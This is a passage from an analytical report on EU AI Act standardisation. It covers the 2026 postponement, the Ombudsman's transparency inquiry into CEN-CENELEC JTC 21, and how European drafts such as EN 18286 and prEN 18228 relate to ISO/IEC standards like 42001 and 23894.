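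The European Union published the amendment on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first of the original dates. EPRS says Parliament and the Council adopted it on 29 May, but the regulation is dated 8 July. According to the amendment's recitals, compliance had become a heavier burden than expected because the standards were late and member states were late in setting up their authorities and systems for conformity assessment. The late standards were therefore a major reason for the postponement, but not the only one.

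Fixed dates have an advantage over the Commission's proposal, because companies that take part in JTC 21 could gain from slow work there if the law could start only once the standards were ready. But the rules will now apply even if the standards are late again. A recruitment software company, for example, has about a year left and still has no cited standard to follow for most of the Act's requirements.

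### The complaint about transparency

The European Ombudsman announced an inquiry in September 2025 (*Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*), after Corporate Europe Observatory complained about the secrecy of this process. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and open up the minutes and working documents. It also argued that a few large companies dominate the work, and that the public should be able to see who writes harmonised standards because they form part of EU law.

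The Commission answered that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it. On this view, the Court's 2024 ruling on access to standards does not cover drafts, agendas or minutes, and the Commission has to refuse access if disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also said that it did not receive the minutes directly and that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Yet five officials from its AI Office have access to JTC 21's folders on that platform.

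On industry dominance, the Commission said companies could reasonably play a central role because they have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. It also pointed to the groups it funds to represent other interests. It gives an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC for consumers and €366,000 to ETUC for workers, for work on all standards, not just AI. Small Business Standards, which received €1.65 million, leads the working group that wrote EN 18286.

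The Commission's distinction between drafts and cited standards may well be right in law, but it leaves citizens without useful information. During the Public Enquiry, they can read a draft and object to a clause, but they cannot find out whether the clause came from an academic or from a company that sells the product.

The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) says that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and that its review of finished standards was meaningful. Anjinho nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made several suggestions. The European Ombudsman published a news item two days later with the headline "Commission asked to enhance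 transparency", which refers to this request for improvement and not to a finding against the Commission.

### If the standards still do not come

Under Article 41 of the 2024 text of the Act, the Commission can adopt common specifications itself as a fallback. It may do so if, for example, the standards bodies miss their deadline or deliver standards that do not adequately address fundamental rights. It must also have cited no suitable standard and not expect to cite one within a reasonable time.

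In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to use this power at that stage. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance is quicker to write but, unlike common specifications, gives no presumption of conformity. To write common specifications, the Commission would have to answer the same unsettled technical questions as JTC 21, and it would lose some of the consensus it says it values in standards.

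The Commission also proposed a reform of the EU's general standardisation rules in October 2026. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, asks for easier public access to standards, clearer governance of technical committees, and more funding for small companies, trade unions and civil society to take part. Any reform will probably come too late for most of the AI drafts. Parliament and the Council took almost eight months to pass the amendment to the AI Act, even with a deadline approaching, and JTC 21 has to finish well before December 2027 for providers to have time to use its standards.

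## When Europe adopts international standards and when it writes its own

JTC 21 could finish sooner by adopting more of SC 42's standards and writing fewer of its own. It has adopted them for terminology and several technical topics. It is writing its own standards for most of the AI Act's requirements, mainly because international standards tend to protect the organisations that use AI, whereas the Act aims to protect the people AI affects.

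### The routes open to JTC 21

JTC 21's internal dashboard of August 2024, which ETUC attached to its newsletter, records how closely each project follows international work. The committee has four main routes:

- It can adopt an ISO/IEC text unchanged, as it did with ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI terms, and ISO/IEC 23053, which describes systems that use machine learning.
- It can adopt a text with European modifications. In 2024 it was considering this for ISO/IEC 42006, on the bodies that audit AI management systems.
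- It can develop a text in parallel with SC 42, so that both sides vote on the same draft. They are doing this with ISO/IEC 24970, on logging, and SC 42 has the lead.
- It can write a European text, as it did with EN 18286.

JTC 21 can also refer to an international document without adopting it, as it planned to do with a specification on measuring the accuracy of classification systems.

The Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO and the Frankfurt Agreement between CENELEC and IEC make adoption and parallel work possible. The European Commission says such agreements allow European standards to refer to international ones or adopt them in full. An adopted text keeps its number and gains the prefix EN, and national bodies then publish their own editions. By August 2024, JTC 21 had also adopted ISO/IEC standards on the data life cycle, the quality of AI systems and risk management, as well as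 technical reports on bias and the robustness of neural networks.

A standard can also start in Europe and move to the international level. JTC 21 started a project on "AI-enhanced nudging", the use of AI to steer people's choices, and then agreed to develop it with SC 42. According to the dashboard, the project needed a new proposal "to remove European references". Removing them mattered little for this project, which the Commission had not requested, but a standard that has to follow the AI Act article by article needs those references.

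### Why adoption does not bring presumption of conformity

DLA Piper's *The role of harmonised standards as tools for AI act compliance* (January 2024) predicted that CEN and CENELEC would adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management systems, and that it would "therefore gain the status of a harmonised European standard". They adopted it in March 2026, but it did not gain that status as a result. Adoption produces a European standard, and a provider gains the presumption of conformity only from a standard that the Commission has cited.

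JTC 21 knew this long before it adopted the text. Its 2024 dashboard notes that the Commission would not harmonise ISO/IEC 42001, that Belgium had voted against activating the project, and that the committee still had to decide whether it needed to adopt the standard.

The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, wrote in its 2024 brief that documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot give presumption of conformity. This rules out ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk management, which JTC 21 adopted in February 2024.

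A standard's international origin does not by itself prevent it from supporting the Act. ETUC expects ISO/IEC 24970, the logging standard, to support at least part of Article 12, which covers record-keeping, if the Commission assesses it favourably.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286

Both standards concern how a company organises its work on AI, so they are easy to confuse. CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) is meant to help an organisation develop or use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives" while meeting its legal and other obligations. It suits any organisation, including one that only uses AI, whereas EN 18286 is for organisations that provide AI systems, primarily high-risk ones. According to Adam Leon Smith's newsletter, "quality" in the draft of EN 18286 meant compliance with the Act's obligations.

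Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company that sells a program for ranking job applicants might build its management system around the goals of faster hiring and fewer complaints. It would have to take the law into account, but work out for itself what the AI Act requires. EN 18286 starts from the Act. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) lists in its contents the reporting of serious incidents, monitoring after sale, consultation on fundamental rights and estimates of the impact on affected people. The company has to address these whatever its business goals are.

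The Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the final Act. The Commission requested a separate standard because the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 differ from those in the Act. JRC agreed that it did not fully match but thought that some clauses were relevant and that the new standard could refer to them. EN 18286 explains how its contents correspond to ISO/IEC 42001 and to ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, so a company that already follows either should be able to reuse part of its work.

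### Risks to companies and risks to people

The difference is clearer in risk management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024) offers guidance that organisations developing, deploying or using AI can adapt to their own context. The JRC saw "fundamental differences" between managing risks to an organisation's objectives, the usual focus of international work, and managing the risks that AI systems pose to individuals.

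Suppose the ranking program wrongly rejects a hundred qualified applicants a month. Few of them will find out, and fewer will sue, so the risk to the company's objectives is small. But each applicant has lost a chance of a job, and Article 9 of the Act requires the company to reduce the risk of such harm to an acceptable level. The company could also use ISO/IEC 23894 to examine the harm to applicants, but it doesn't have to, because the standard is only guidance.

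In 2024 JTC 21 declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO/IEC, because of what ETUC calls "the specificities of the European context". It also had little European precedent to draw on. Gornet and Maxwell point out that the EU had never before used harmonised standards to attest to compliance with fundamental rights.

The European draft on risk management, prEN 18228, went to CEN's members for Public Enquiry in May 2026 (CEN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026, cover). According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, a provider works throughout its system's life cycle to identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, control those risks, and monitor whether the controls work. ETUC adds that the draft explicitly considers the needs of vulnerable people.

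The draft also requires providers to establish objective criteria for which risks are acceptable. The recruitment company would have to consider the harm to applicants, but it would still write the criteria for judging that harm. So the European draft is much clearer than ISO/IEC 23894 about whose risks count, but it improves less on how to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### The JRC's expectations and the drafts in 2026

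The JRC's brief lists six characteristics that standards for the Act should have. The table compares them with what the standards bodies and others have published about the standards. Most of this material is scopes and summaries, which are better evidence of what a standard covers than of how well it covers it.

| What JRC expected | Position in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| A focus on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | prEN 18228 covers these risks, and EN 18286 includes consultation on fundamental rights |
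| A focus on AI systems and products throughout their life cycle | prEN 18228 follows the system's life cycle, while EN 18286 mainly concerns the organisation |
| Clear and sufficiently prescriptive requirements | prEN 18284 defines measures of dataset quality, but prEN 18228 has providers set their own risk criteria |
| Use across sectors, with additions for particular types of system | EN 18286 applies to any sector, and separate drafts cover computer vision and language |
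| Coverage of state-of-the-art techniques, including generative AI | JTC 21's main titles include none on generative AI |
| Standards that fit together | A report explaining how they relate was still under development in July |

The drafts do best on the first point, which was the main reason for writing European texts. The third is harder to judge. The JRC accepted that standards could not set a threshold or a remedy for every system, and asked instead for clear criteria that providers must follow when choosing their own. Letting providers set their own risk criteria meets that request only if the final text limits them enough that an inspector can reject a bad choice.

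Generative AI is the most obvious gap. JRC wanted the standards to work for high-risk systems that contain general-purpose models. In February 2024 JTC 21's managers expected the revised standardisation request to include generative AI as a separate item, but the Commission's list still has the original ten areas. International texts can't fill the gap yet, since Portail Qualité listed SC 42's guidance on the risks of generative AI as under development in July 2026. The general standards may partly cover generative AI, as the datasets draft is for use with any AI technology. But if the recruitment company builds its program on another firm's language model, it may be unable to inspect the training data and would then struggle to apply a standard on their quality.

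The standards also depend on one another while they are unfinished. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* refers readers to an annex of prEN 18228 for more on fundamental rights, but prEN 18228 was still at the Enquiry stage when EN 18286 came out. The overview report should make such links easier to follow. But according to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, it will contain no requirements or guidance of its own and will give no presumption of conformity.

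### Speed, trade and control

Adopting a finished text is quick. The Enquiry on ISO/IEC 42001 closed on 12 February 2026, and CEN published the standard the next month. EN 18286 was published nearly six months after its Enquiry closed. This comparison somewhat overstates the speed advantage of adoption, because ISO/IEC 42001 did not have to satisfy the Commission.

Common standards also spare companies duplicate work, since a firm that sells the same software in Ireland, Canada and Japan would rather test it once. In its 2024 report on its ICT standards committee, NSAI warns that national and regional requirements add a significant burden to manufacturing and can lower the quality of products on the market, and it welcomes the growing programme of work at ISO and IEC. The warning is about manufacturing in general, and the report also mentions JTC 21's expanding programme as a European development.

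One reason for Europe to write its own standards is control. Hennessy and Mügge, political scientists at the University of Amsterdam, describe a dilemma for the EU, which has strong incentives to delegate detailed technical rules but needs to keep control of them because they are so political. The Commission oversees CEN and CENELEC closely but has less influence over ISO and IEC, whose members come from all over the world. It can fund European experts to take part in ISO and IEC work, and it can decline to cite the resulting standards.

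International work is not always faster, either. The international logging standard was at an early stage in August 2024 and reached its final draft only in spring 2026, about when a European draft on logging, prEN 18229-1, entered its Enquiry. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), JTC 21's November 2025 calendar included assumptions about when supporting ISO/IEC standards would be ready. If SC 42 is late, a European standard that relies on its text may be late too.

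Logging nevertheless suggests a sensible compromise. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes how the two logging texts divide the work. ISO/IEC 24970 includes a common information model, so developers everywhere can record events in a similar way. The Act requires more than a common format, and the JRC wanted standards to set criteria for which events to log, including situations that may create risks. It proposed a similar arrangement for transparency, with European requirements added to an international list of the types of information. Sharing texts works well where the purpose of the standard makes little difference, but badly where the standard has to determine whose interests come first.

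The Commission's proposed reform of the standardisation rules would allow more use of outside technical specifications under defined conditions and give other standards organisations a role, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

### Hallensleben and Walshe on the balance

Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair, has consistently favoured using international work where it fits. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request* (2024), a presentation from the management team he leads, lists ways the committee could produce solid standards in two years instead of three to five. The first is "Adopt or Adapt from ISO/IEC". But the slides also list risk management, trustworthiness and data governance as subjects for European texts.

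By late 2025 Hallensleben was also listing a "complex relationship with international standardisation" among challenges and risks. *AI standards and guidelines for European organisations* (Hallensleben, 2025) says the complexity concerns both content and timelines. He still recommended adopting international standards, directly or with modifications, "wherever possible", and making "judicious" use of parallel development. The history of the logging standard supports his caution about timelines, and the history of ISO/IEC 42001 supports his caution about content.

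Walshe does not appear to have said publicly whether JTC 21 should adopt ISO/IEC standards. His work on AI standards has been mainly in SC 42. In his 2022 slides, he wrote that "Global Trade requires interoperability and collaboration" and devoted a slide to SC 42.

He would probably favour adopting an international standard where a suitable one exists. If every region described data differently, suppliers would have to adapt their products for each market, which his "interoperability by consensus" is meant to prevent. But the same slides call standardisation a priority for the European Digital Single Market and describe an EU project whose mission includes promoting "EU interests and values through standards". Nothing in them suggests that he would object to a European standard written for a European law.

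The inference is strongest for shared vocabulary, data formats and logs, where a common standard helps nearly everyone, and much weaker for risk management, where interoperability resolves few of the questions.
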